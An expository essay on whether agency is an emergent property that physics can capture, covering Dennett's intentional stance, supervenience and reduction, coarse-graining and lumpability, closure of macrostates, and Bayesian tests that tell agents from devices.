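# Is agency an emergent property, and can a physical account capture it?

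## Agents, levels of description and what reduction claims

An agent is a bounded system that originates actions and adjusts them toward a goal, and agency is the property of being one. People and other animals are the usual examples, but many writers extend the word to bacteria, firms and some machines. All of these are collections of particles, and physics describes particles without mentioning goals. Philosophers, biologists and physicists disagree about how agency relates to that physical description. Some treat it as a pattern that appears only in a coarse description of matter, which groups many detailed states together. Others look for a physical definition that would apply in the same form to a cell and to a society.

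A wall thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described at three levels. Described as molecules, it is a lump of metal and plastic containing a strip of two bonded metals, which bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. Described as a feedback circuit, it is a sensor and a switch in a loop with a boiler. The switch closes below the set temperature, the boiler warms the room, and the warmth opens the switch. Described as something with an aim, it wants the room at 20 degrees, registers that the room is colder, and turns on the boiler. All three descriptions give the same prediction for a room at 15 degrees. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the strategies behind them in *True Believers* (1981). The physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its constitution and the laws of physics, the design stance from what it is built to do, and the intentional stance from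 the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its place ought to have.

### Four conditions on agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) started from ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this and included adaptation in their full definition. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) list adaptation separately in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, so they have four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of action, having a goal, and adapting.

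An observer can draw a boundary round anything. The pen, paper, computer and lamp on a desk are a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. They argue that if an observer has to mark off the agent, and the observer is also an agent, then someone else has to mark off the observer, and so on in a regress.

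Being the source of action is harder to pin down than it looks. Energy is a poor test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better: except for a split second at the edge, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through almost the same motions. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that constrain how the two interact:

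$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

The two rate equations treat agent and environment alike. The asymmetry is in the last expression, where for some interval T the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to free fall, and the cliff has no comparable effect on her. This characterisation is described in the paper as still incomplete.

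With a goal comes the possibility of failure. A planet cannot fail to obey gravity, whereas a bacterium swimming toward food can fail to get there. Adaptation then means that the system changes its dealings with its surroundings in a way that serves the goal. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the change has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. They tried their three main conditions on five cases:

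| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering toward nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

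The thermostat is harder to classify. It has a casing, and it closes its own switch when the room is cold. It meets the four conditions if they are read loosely, and Abel and colleagues use it as their working example. It fails them as Barandiaran and colleagues intend them, because a person set the 20-degree target and nothing the thermostat does keeps it in existence. Much of the later disagreement about agency starts from what it means for a goal or an action to be a system's own.

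### What the parts fix

Whatever the verdict on the thermostat, hardly anyone thinks that it could start aiming at 22 degrees while every atom in and around it stayed as it was. The name for this kind of dependence is supervenience: no higher-level difference without a lower-level difference. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, illustrate it with a molecule, whose properties cannot change unless something changes among its atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* entry gives an exact version from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. A family of properties A supervenes on a family B when, necessarily, anything with a property F in A also has some property G in B, such that whatever has G must have F:

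$$\Box\,\forall x\,\forall F\in A\,\big[Fx\rightarrow\exists G\in B\,\big(Gx\wedge\Box\,\forall y\,(Gy\rightarrow Fy)\big)\big]$$

A thermostat's aim supervenes on the device together with what it is connected to. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Two physically identical devices could therefore have different aims if they are connected to different things.

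In the formula, G guarantees F, but F does not determine which G is present, and there are often a great many possibilities. This is called multiple realisability. In Dennett's example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many other finger movements and vocal cord vibrations, even those of a different broker, would have had almost the same effect on the market.

The philosopher Christian List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, treats a level of description as a way of sorting all the possible states of the world into classes, ignoring differences within a class. Each full specification of the parts is a microstate, each class is a macrostate, and the sorting rule is a coarse-graining. All the ways of ordering those 500 shares, for example, fall into one class. One level is higher than another if its classes are strictly coarser, so some pairs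 of levels can't be ranked. Biology and geology may both be higher than physics, for instance, without either being higher than the other.

List defines reduction just as precisely. If each level has its own language, one language reduces to another when some function translates every sentence of the first into an equivalent sentence of the second and preserves negation and consistency. This requires much more than supervenience. A physical translation of "she ordered 500 shares" would have to cover all the different movements that could count as placing the order, and physics alone gives no reason to group them. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a parallel case, an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. A determined reductionist can fairly answer that a translation may be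 as long and ugly as necessary, but anyone compiling it would need the concept of a share order to know which movements to include.

Potter and Mitchell distinguish vertical from horizontal reduction. Vertical reduction redescribes the whole system at a smaller scale, as when someone describes an entire thermostat as molecules. Horizontal reduction attributes what the system does to one of its parts, as when someone says the metal strip switched on the boiler. Explaining a person's action by one belief, or by one group of neurons, is horizontal reduction, and it can leave the person out of the explanation even without describing them as atoms.

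### Emergence and physicalism

Emergent properties depend on a thing's parts but are also partly independent of them. In weak emergence, the higher level shows new regularities, but the lower-level facts and laws still fix them. A flock of birds wheels and splits in ways that no single bird does, yet the birds' movements determine everything about the flock. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, also requires that the pattern cannot be deduced analytically and can be found only by simulating the parts. This added requirement concerns what investigators can work out, since a flock would depend on its birds just as much if someone found a way to deduce the pattern without a simulation.

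In strong emergence, the lower-level facts and laws do not settle all the higher-level facts. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its classic statement in 1925. He held that certain wholes have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. Chemical compounds looked like promising examples until quantum chemistry blurred the border between chemistry and physics. Current candidates include consciousness and free will. Weak and strong emergentists usually differ over how to interpret the inner box in the formula above. Weak emergentists say that G brings F with it in every possible world. Strong emergentists say that it does so only given certain laws of nature, some of which concern wholes and are as basic as any in physics.

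The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines physicalism as the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine all natural phenomena. This rules out strong emergence but allows weak emergence. Reductive physicalists also hold that every real property is identical with a physical property or can be fully explained in physical terms. Barandiaran compares such a property to "a dozen", a handy label that adds nothing to twelve ones. Non-reductive physicalists accept that the physical facts determine everything but deny that every real property is identical with a physical one. They say that a headache is always some state of a nervous system, but that different nervous systems can have the same headache in different states, so having the headache is not the same property as being in any particular state. In his exclusion argument, Kim asks whether the headache then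 causes anything that the neurons do not. Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or desires to reduce, and that these concepts will be abandoned as phlogiston was.

### Marr's levels and the word "algorithmic"

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed that researchers describe a cognitive process at three levels, which Abel and colleagues list as the hardware, the algorithmic and the computational. The computational level is what the system has to achieve, which for the thermostat is a room at 20 degrees. The algorithmic level is the procedure: compare the reading with the set value, close the switch if the reading is lower, and open it if the reading is higher. The hardware level is what carries out the procedure, such as a bending strip or a chip.

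In the claim that agency is best stated as an algorithm, "algorithm" refers to Marr's middle level. An algorithmic description of an agent gives a procedure that leads from inputs, beliefs and goals to outputs, but does not specify what runs it. The goal comes from the computational level, and the procedure takes it as given. Usage varies, though. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses "algorithmic" for the low-level workings of an AI system and contrasts them with its beliefs and goals. A description he would call agential is closer to what others call algorithmic.

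### Three questions in one

People who say that we are "just atoms" may mean any of three things. They may mean that an agent is nothing over and above its parts, which is a claim about what exists. They may mean that physics gives the best predictions and explanations of what agents do. Or they may mean that choice, responsibility and moral standing are illusions. People often make these claims together, and often take an argument for one as an argument for all three.

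One can hold that there is nothing but the parts and still deny that a description of the parts tells us all we want to know. Dennett, developing an objection by Robert Nozick, imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from microphysics and do not need to talk about beliefs. The story does not require human beings to be more than particles. Yet Dennett argues that if the Martians predicted the movements by which someone orders shares, but did not see that other movements could have placed the same order, they would have missed a real pattern.

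Barandiaran calculates that a whispered word, which can set millions of people moving to another country, carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy, while pushing the same bodies there would take something like 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ joules. He infers that reasons belong in the explanation of their movement. The conclusion may well be right, but the energy ratio alone does not establish it. A spark in a dry forest also releases vastly more energy than it contains, and trees do not act for reasons. The listeners' understanding seems to be what matters, since the same whisper in a language they did not know would not have made them move.

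List observes that a judge who distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker is asking whether the accused had ordinary powers of choice and control, not whether they could break the laws of nature. If responsibility requires only those powers, reducing agency to physics would not obviously threaten it, though free-will sceptics think responsibility requires more.

In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) separates theses that a single position can combine. They concern supervenience, whether causal explanations in the special sciences can do without higher-level properties, and whether the agential level differs in kind from the physical one. Someone could accept the supervenience thesis and reject the other two.

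### Two approaches

Dennett and List both treat agency as a coarse-grained pattern. For Dennett, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, that system is a believer in the fullest sense, and there is nothing further to find out. He says that adopting the stance is optional, but how well it works is an objective fact. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of intentional explanation as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The two would agree about which systems are agents in most actual cases, but they disagree about what makes it true that a system is an agent.

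The rival approach looks for a scale-free definition, which takes the same form for systems of any size. Its best-known advocates are the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the physicist Chris Fields and the biologist Michael Levin, who apply talk of goals to cells and tissues as well as whole animals. Friston marks off a system by its Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once their values are known. He describes what happens inside as the reduction of a quantity called free energy. The approach is attractive because, if physics can determine where an agent stops, no observer has to draw the boundary, and the regress about boundaries would not arise.

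The ambition to define agency physically also creates a difficulty, because such a definition has to determine whether, or at least to what degree, a thermostat is an agent, and do the same for everything else with an inside and an outside. Someone who thinks of agency as a useful pattern can dismiss the thermostat as unimportant. Dennett more or less does, calling it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment.

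## When a coarse description has laws of its own

If an agent is a pattern in a coarse description of matter, a lot depends on which description it is, because most are useless for prediction. Someone could sort a thermostat's states by whether the number of air molecules in the left half of its casing is odd or even. This rule is definite, but the answer changes countless times a second, and predicting the next one would require tracking the molecules. Sorting the same states by the temperature of the metal strip and the position of the switch works much better. Those two facts and the room's temperature are nearly all anyone needs to predict what the strip and switch will do next.

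A coarse-graining is useful when the present macrostate is enough to predict the next one and more detail about the parts would not improve the prediction. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, stress that this is unusual, because throwing away information about a system normally ruins prediction. Astronomers can predict the Earth's path from the positions and momenta of the centres of mass in the solar system, ignoring nearly everything about the atoms, but they could not predict it from an arbitrary selection of facts about those atoms.

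### Lumpability

The condition is easiest to state exactly for a Markov chain, a system that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose that someone sorts the states into classes and records only the class at each step. The record is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if every state in a class has the same total probability of moving to each other class. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives this result as the Kemeny–Snell lumpability theorem, and the term for a partition that meets the condition is "strongly lumpable". In symbols, for any two states x and x′ in the same class, and for every class C:

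$$\sum_{y\in C}P(x\to y)=\sum_{y\in C}P(x'\to y)$$

Suppose a system has three states, grouped into A = {1, 2} and B = {3}. If it moves to state 3 with probability 0.3 from either state 1 or state 2, it goes from A to B with probability 0.3, and knowing which of the two states it is in doesn't improve the prediction. States 1 and 2 can still differ in how the system moves within A. For example, it might usually stay in state 1 but usually move from state 2 to state 1, which doesn't change the probability of moving to B.

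Now let state 2 move to state 3 with probability 0.5 instead. If w is the probability that a system in A is in state 1, then

$$P(A\to B)=0.3\,w+0.5\,(1-w)$$

which can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The value of w also shifts over time. Suppose the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2 and never moves directly between them. Its chance of leaving A on the first step is 0.40. If it is still in A after that, it is more likely to be in state 1, because state 2 empties faster. The chance of leaving therefore drops to about 0.38 on the second step and 0.37 on the third, and it keeps drifting toward 0.3. An observer who saw only A and B would find that the system's behaviour depended on how long it had been in A, although in the full description only the present state matters.

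A dependence on history can therefore be a sign that the macrostates leave something out. Shalizi and Moore use this idea to define good macrostates in *What Is a Macrostate?*. Observers start with the variables they can measure. If these do not predict their own future, the observers add variables, which divides the classes more finely. The process stops when the variables do predict their own future, and the resulting classes are good macrostates. Each set of starting variables has a unique coarsest partition that meets this condition. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are already enough. In the three-state example with unequal probabilities, the only finer partition is the full description. The system's dynamics determine how much must be added to the variables the observer chose at the start.

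### Three kinds of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the idea to processes with memory. Their example is a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues ask when a natural system has a level like this, and define three ways a level can be self-contained, or closed.

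Informational closure is about prediction. Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Z is informationally closed if someone who already knows the past of Z would gain nothing, in predicting its future, by also learning the past of X:

$$I(X_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}}\mid Z_{\text{past}})=0$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

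The definition of causal closure compares two ways of grouping histories. The first groups together all pasts of the detailed process X that give the same probabilities for the future of the coarse process Z. The second does the same using only the pasts of Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference in X that matters to Z's future shows up in Z itself. Someone could then steer Z by setting Z, without attending to the parts.

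Rosas and colleagues define computational closure using a process's ε-machine, the simplest machine that reproduces the process's statistics. Each state of the ε-machine is a group of pasts that predict the same future. A coarse description Z of a process X is computationally closed if merging states of X's ε-machine yields Z's ε-machine.

They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For coarse-grainings that depend only on the present microstate, both also imply computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. One of their counterexamples has four states, with 1 and 2 in class A and 3 and 4 in class B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A and states 2 and 4 always lead to B, with either member of the class equally likely. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin tosses. A machine for coin tosses needs only one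 state, which can be obtained by merging all the states of X's machine, so the process is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because someone who knew the microstate could predict the next letter with certainty.

Informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the ε-machine, and computational closure to weak lumpability, which may hold only for particular starting probabilities. A small disturbance can therefore destroy computational closure but leave informational closure intact. Because causal and informational closure are equivalent, the word "causal" adds little here. Rosas and colleagues accept that their result guarantees something about interventions only if X includes everything relevant, and that otherwise the groups are a best guess at the causes.

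One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. It has n molecules. Each step selects one of them at random, and with probability q that molecule changes chambers. The full description says where every molecule is, and the coarse one gives only the number z in the first chamber. That number changes as follows:

$$P(z\to z-1)=\frac{qz}{n},\qquad P(z\to z+1)=\frac{q(n-z)}{n},\qquad P(z\to z)=1-q$$

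Only z appears on the right-hand sides, so it doesn't matter which molecules are where. With 40 molecules, about a trillion arrangements reduce to 41 macrostates without making the prediction of z any less accurate. All three kinds of closure hold. But the model is exact partly because molecules are chosen at random. Real molecules have velocities, and if those in the first chamber all happened to be heading for the opening, z would fall faster than the formula predicts.

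Rosas and colleagues also give an example closer to a mind, the Hopfield network. This is a simple model of memory in which artificial neurons settle into whichever stored pattern most resembles their present activity. The probability that each neuron is on at the next step depends only on how far the present activity overlaps with each stored pattern. A short list of overlaps is therefore a closed level, and one can describe the recall of a memory exactly without mentioning single neurons. This lends some support to the idea that an algorithmic description of a thinking system could have exact laws, but it is far from showing that a person's beliefs and goals form such a level. Rosas and colleagues also warn that estimating ε-machines from data on large systems is hard.

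Closure tests whether a description in terms of goals and beliefs could have laws of its own, but passing the test does not make a system an agent. The Ehrenfest gas passes, even though a gas in a container fails all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency.

### Where agency fits among types of emergence

Carroll and Parola start from the deterministic version of the same requirement. Let Φ be the rule that takes a microstate a to its macrostate, and let each level have a law E that takes the present state to the next one. The higher-level theory emerges from the lower one when

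$$\Phi\big(E_{\text{micro}}(a)\big)=E_{\text{macro}}\big(\Phi(a)\big)$$

A coarse description has a law of its own when running the detailed law and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse law. In this account, the match may be approximate and may hold only in a limited domain. Its types of emergence differ mainly in how the parts of the higher-level theory relate to the parts of the lower-level one.

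| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The equation holds, with no division of the system into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, local and direct | Each large part consists of particular neighbouring small parts, and Φ has a short formula | A fluid made of molecules |
| 1b, local and incompressible | As in 1a, but Φ has to list the microstates more or less one by one | A glider, a small shape that travels across the grid of the Game of Life |
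| 2, nonlocal | Higher-level items depend on scattered parts, or interact without regard to which parts are neighbours | A mental state, or a treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The higher level has extra variables that the microstate does not fix | Consciousness, according to strong emergentists |

The first four rows of the table are kinds of weak emergence, and the last is close to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola count weakly emergent structures as real in the sense of Dennett's essay "Real Patterns", because it is a substantial fact about the underlying physics that we can predict successfully from so little data.

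They put mental states in Type 2 because a state of mind corresponds to a state of all the neurons, not just a localised group. Many goals seem to belong there too because, like the thermostat's aim, they depend on things outside the agent's boundary. A broker's order for shares, for example, depends on a stock exchange. But the centre of mass of a person falling off a ladder is Type 1a, like that of any other object. A bacterium may also be a simpler case than the broker, if its goal is just to keep its own processes going. Agency therefore has no single place in the classification, although Type 2 suits people's beliefs and goals best.

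Type 3 would be right if people made choices that the states of their particles did not fix. According to Carroll and Parola, the law for each particle would then need an extra term, multiplied by a factor that is zero in experiments on a few particles and nonzero when matter is arranged in some special way, as in a brain. Particle physicists could have missed such a term, since they mostly study a few particles at a time. But Carroll and Parola see nothing in current physics to suggest that it exists and many reasons to doubt it. Anyone who proposed it would have to show, for instance, that it did not break conservation laws by more than experiments permit.

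### Arithmetic and transistors

When someone enters 7 × 8 on a pocket calculator, we can use arithmetic, a coarse description of what the device does, to predict that the display will show 56. In principle, a physicist could reach the same prediction from a fine description, by following the charge in every transistor.

The most obvious difference is that the first prediction takes a moment and the second would take a large computer. Rosas and colleagues discuss a case where this matters in practice, the simulation of refugees moving between places. The computation needed to simulate every person grows in proportion to the number of people. Under certain conditions the numbers of people at each place are lumpable, and the computation needed to simulate only those numbers depends mainly on how many places there are.

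Arithmetic is a coarse description of a calculator, but it predicts the calculator's answers very well. A simulation of the transistors could hardly do better at predicting the answer to 7 × 8, though it could also predict how warm the case gets and when the battery will run out. Arithmetic does get some answers wrong. Many cheap calculators keep only a limited number of digits, so they give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 instead of 1. A slightly finer description, which includes the number of digits and the rounding rule, predicts this result without mentioning transistors.

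The coarse description also transfers to other hardware. The same arithmetic predicts the result on a phone or an abacus, whereas a circuit diagram of one calculator may not help predict what a different model will do. However, Rosas and colleagues point out that the causal relations among a system's parts determine which coarse processes it can run, so some processes may need particular kinds of material.

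When parts fail, the fine description predicts better than the coarse one. If the chip overheats, the display may show 58 or nothing at all, while arithmetic still predicts 56. The coarse description is no longer lumpable, because the class of states in which someone has pressed 7 × 8 contains both cool and hot microstates, and these have different probabilities of leading to a display of 56. This did not matter while the chip stayed cool. A user can partly repair the coarse description in the way Shalizi and Moore propose, by adding temperature as a variable, but predicting which digit will go wrong would still require describing the circuits.

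Predictions from beliefs and goals have much the same strengths and weaknesses. Someone who knows a commuter's job and habits can predict with little effort that she will be on the 8:15 train, and the same reasoning works for other commuters whose brains differ from hers in many ways. If she has a stroke on the platform, the prediction fails, and a neurologist can better predict what she will do next. The failure shows that the description in terms of goals has a limited domain, but the description may still have been true of her the day before.

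### Searching for a good coarse-graining

Carroll and Parola leave open when such descriptions exist. Trying every way to group a system's states is feasible only for tiny systems. *A Strict Gap Between Relaxed and Partition-Constrained Spectral Compression* (2026) checks all 90 ways to sort six states into three classes, but there are more than 50 trillion ways to sort twenty states into any number of classes. Most groupings don't yield a description with laws of its own, since lumpability is the exception, as Rosas and colleagues note.

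Symmetry can narrow the search for such descriptions. The Ehrenfest gas is lumpable because swapping any two molecules leaves the dynamics unchanged, so only the number of molecules in each container matters. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) applies the same idea to systems in which arriving items pair off with compatible ones. The symmetries of the graph showing which items are compatible indicate which states can be grouped.

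Where no exact coarse law exists, an approximate one may be good enough. A network of 100 people, each either healthy or infected, has about 10³⁰ microstates. *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (2025) and *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) treat standard simplifications of such systems as approximate lumpings. The coarse chain has laws of its own, but its probabilities need not match those of the detailed system at all times. An approximate law is probably the more realistic standard for agents, since nobody expects beliefs and goals to predict behaviour exactly.

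*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that no general method can find the best coarse description. It first argues that a concise coarse law may not exist. The proof uses a simple cellular automaton that can run any program. The automaton's starting state contains a random string of symbols, and the macrostate is whichever symbol the machine is reading. The coarse history is then the random string, and knowing the automaton's rules does not help to shorten it. The paper also argues that even where a concise law exists, no algorithm is guaranteed to find it, because such an algorithm would in effect compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which is provably impossible.

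These are worst-case results, so they still allow for a good deal of success in practice. Someone with the full table of probabilities for a finite Markov chain can test any partition for lumpability by adding up entries, and Rosas and colleagues cite an algorithm that constructs the coarsest lumpable partition. But nobody has such a table for a person. The preprint also explains why physics has so many concise laws. Averages over many weakly related parts settle to a few stable numbers, repeated coarse-graining often makes most details irrelevant, and symmetries restrict the form a coarse law can take. It is an open question how far any of this helps with agents, whose parts are neither interchangeable nor weakly related.

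A search also needs a stronger standard of success than closure. Shalizi and Moore point out that one could put every microstate into a single class and always be correct in predicting that the system will stay in it. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, therefore require a coarse-graining to improve some chosen attribute of the description. One candidate is effective information, which measures in bits how much a system's present state determines its next state when the present state is set at random. Different attributes can favour different coarse-grainings, and several may do equally well on the same attribute. Two people can therefore choose different coarse descriptions of the same system without disagreeing about how it behaves.

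## Identifying an agent by the algorithm that best predicts it

When several coarse descriptions fit the same system, one reason to choose a description that uses beliefs and goals is that it predicts a lot with little effort. Dennett built his account of agency on this idea, and since 2018 several groups of researchers have turned it into calculations. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if the best way to predict it is to work out what would achieve a given goal in a given situation.

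When we use Dennett's design stance, we assume that a thing works as it was built to, and when we use his intentional stance, we assume that it acts rationally. The physical stance needs neither assumption. Because these assumptions can be false, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, ranks the stances: when their predictions conflict, the physical stance takes priority over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance. But the intentional stance takes the least computation and the physical stance takes the most. If someone throws a brick at a woman, we can easily predict that she will duck by assuming that she sees it and doesn't want to be hurt. We could not hope to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles.

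A handy way of predicting might still rest on a fiction, so Dennett needs a test for when a pattern is real.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars, but it gets some dots wrong at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions at about ten bits per exception. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it, and data with no shorter description are random.

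The saving shrinks as the errors increase. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 of them at ten bits each takes far more than 900 bits. A more efficient code exploits the fact that most dots are right. If p is the proportion of wrong dots, it needs about

$$900\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits, plus a few to describe the bars. For p = 0.25 this is about 730, so the bars still save nearly a fifth. For p = 0.5 it is 900, and the saving disappears. Dennett concludes that the pattern has gone too, even though the same program printed the picture.

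Often nobody needs to know which dots are wrong, and "bars with 25% noise" is an adequate description. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and accepts a lot of losses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he works much harder for each bet. If both get rich, both have found real patterns. Everyday talk of beliefs and desires is like Jones's system. It is quick but sometimes wrong, and it can remain useful even if a neuroscientist could predict better with more work.

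### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett's other example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and for any other number it will be off. Someone taking the physical stance can predict every later state without error by applying this rule to the whole grid.

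Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that recovers its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. The cells themselves don't move, but people who know about gliders and eaters can predict what large arrangements will do without computing each cell. Predicting this way is called taking the design stance. It sometimes fails because stray debris can break a glider.

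Enthusiasts have shown that such parts could make up a universal computer, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew which arrangements of cells stood for which moves could adopt the intentional stance and predict that White will capture the queen. Dennett compares the effort of finding White's best move in one's head with the effort of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction can be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine.

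The example doesn't fit Dennett's test quite as neatly as the dots do. The rule and the starting grid already exactly describe everything that will happen, and for a long game they are far shorter than a list of every cell at every tick. The chess description is shorter still, but only because it leaves out nearly everything except the moves. Its greatest advantage is saving computation, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

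Dennett's critics disagree about what the success of the intentional stance shows. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replies that a tidy pattern can come from an untidy process. He starts with blurred clusters of dots, repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line, and gives all three the majority colour. Sharp bars gradually appear, though no step in the procedure refers to bars. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop explaining behaviour by beliefs. Dennett accepts that neuroscience could predict more of the noise but doubts that the gain would be worth the work. He also rejects Richard Rorty's suggestion that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. He argues that people can win bets by using a real pattern, whereas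 astrologers get rich by selling their predictions.

### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice of stance into a comparison of probabilities. They describe a device by a rule that gives the probabilities of its next output from its past inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by a goal and a model of its environment, and derive the agent's outputs by working out which ones serve the goal.

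A falling stone is a poor agent, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("start heating when the room is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing the network's mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system that only reacts can still be easiest to describe as an agent.

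Let x be the inputs and y the outputs so far. Orseau and colleagues compute the average probability that a set of device models gives to y, written M_d, and the average that a set of agent models gives to it, written M_g. If an observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depended only on the cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, so there were more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and took the best route to it, apart from some errors. The odds below follow from the likelihoods in their paper.

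| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Near certainty |
| Toward one balloon, then toward another | Agent, if its goal may change | Over 10¹⁴ to 1 |
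| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would get there, whereas a fairly simple device could have taken the direct path. In the fifth case, the device description fits better if the agent models must keep a single goal throughout. The random path fits neither kind of model well, and the device description is chosen only because there is no third option.

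The result also depends on which models the researchers include. A triangle heading for a fifth object would look like a poor agent, because none of the agent models has that goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

Orseau and colleagues also face the problem that arose with the chess player. If a model's prior probability depends only on its length, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed-length program that turns goals into actions. Agent descriptions then have only a limited advantage, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. They add that agent models may need an extra penalty under this prior, because the computing time for their planning isn't counted.

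### Six trials in a maze

The same arithmetic works for an animal in a maze with four arms. On each of six trials, an experimenter puts food in an arm chosen at random, and each time the animal goes straight to it. Suppose that an agent seeking food would choose correctly with probability 0.9. The chance that it succeeds six times is 0.9⁶, or 0.531. A device that chose arms at random would do so with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1/4096. The ratio is

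$$\frac{0.9^6}{(1/4)^6}=0.531\times4096\approx2177$$

Each success multiplies the odds by 3.6. Someone who began by thinking agency was 100 times less likely than random choice should end up thinking it is about 22 times more likely.

But a random device is a weak alternative to compare with an agent. Suppose the animal has a reflex that turns it toward the strongest smell of food, and the reflex also works 90% of the time. The reflex model then also gives the six successes a probability of 0.531, so the ratio between agent and reflex is 1. Another thousand trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, since both give the same probability to every choice the animal could make.

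A better experiment would separate the food from its smell by sealing the food in an odourless box and putting a scented empty dish in the opposite arm. An agent that had been using smell as a clue would make mistakes at first, so the experimenter should let the animal practise before counting its choices. The reflex would still go to the dish 90% of the time and, if it spread its errors evenly among the other arms, to the food about one time in thirty. If the animal then found the food six times in a row, the odds would shift by a factor of 27⁶, or nearly 400 million, toward the agent.

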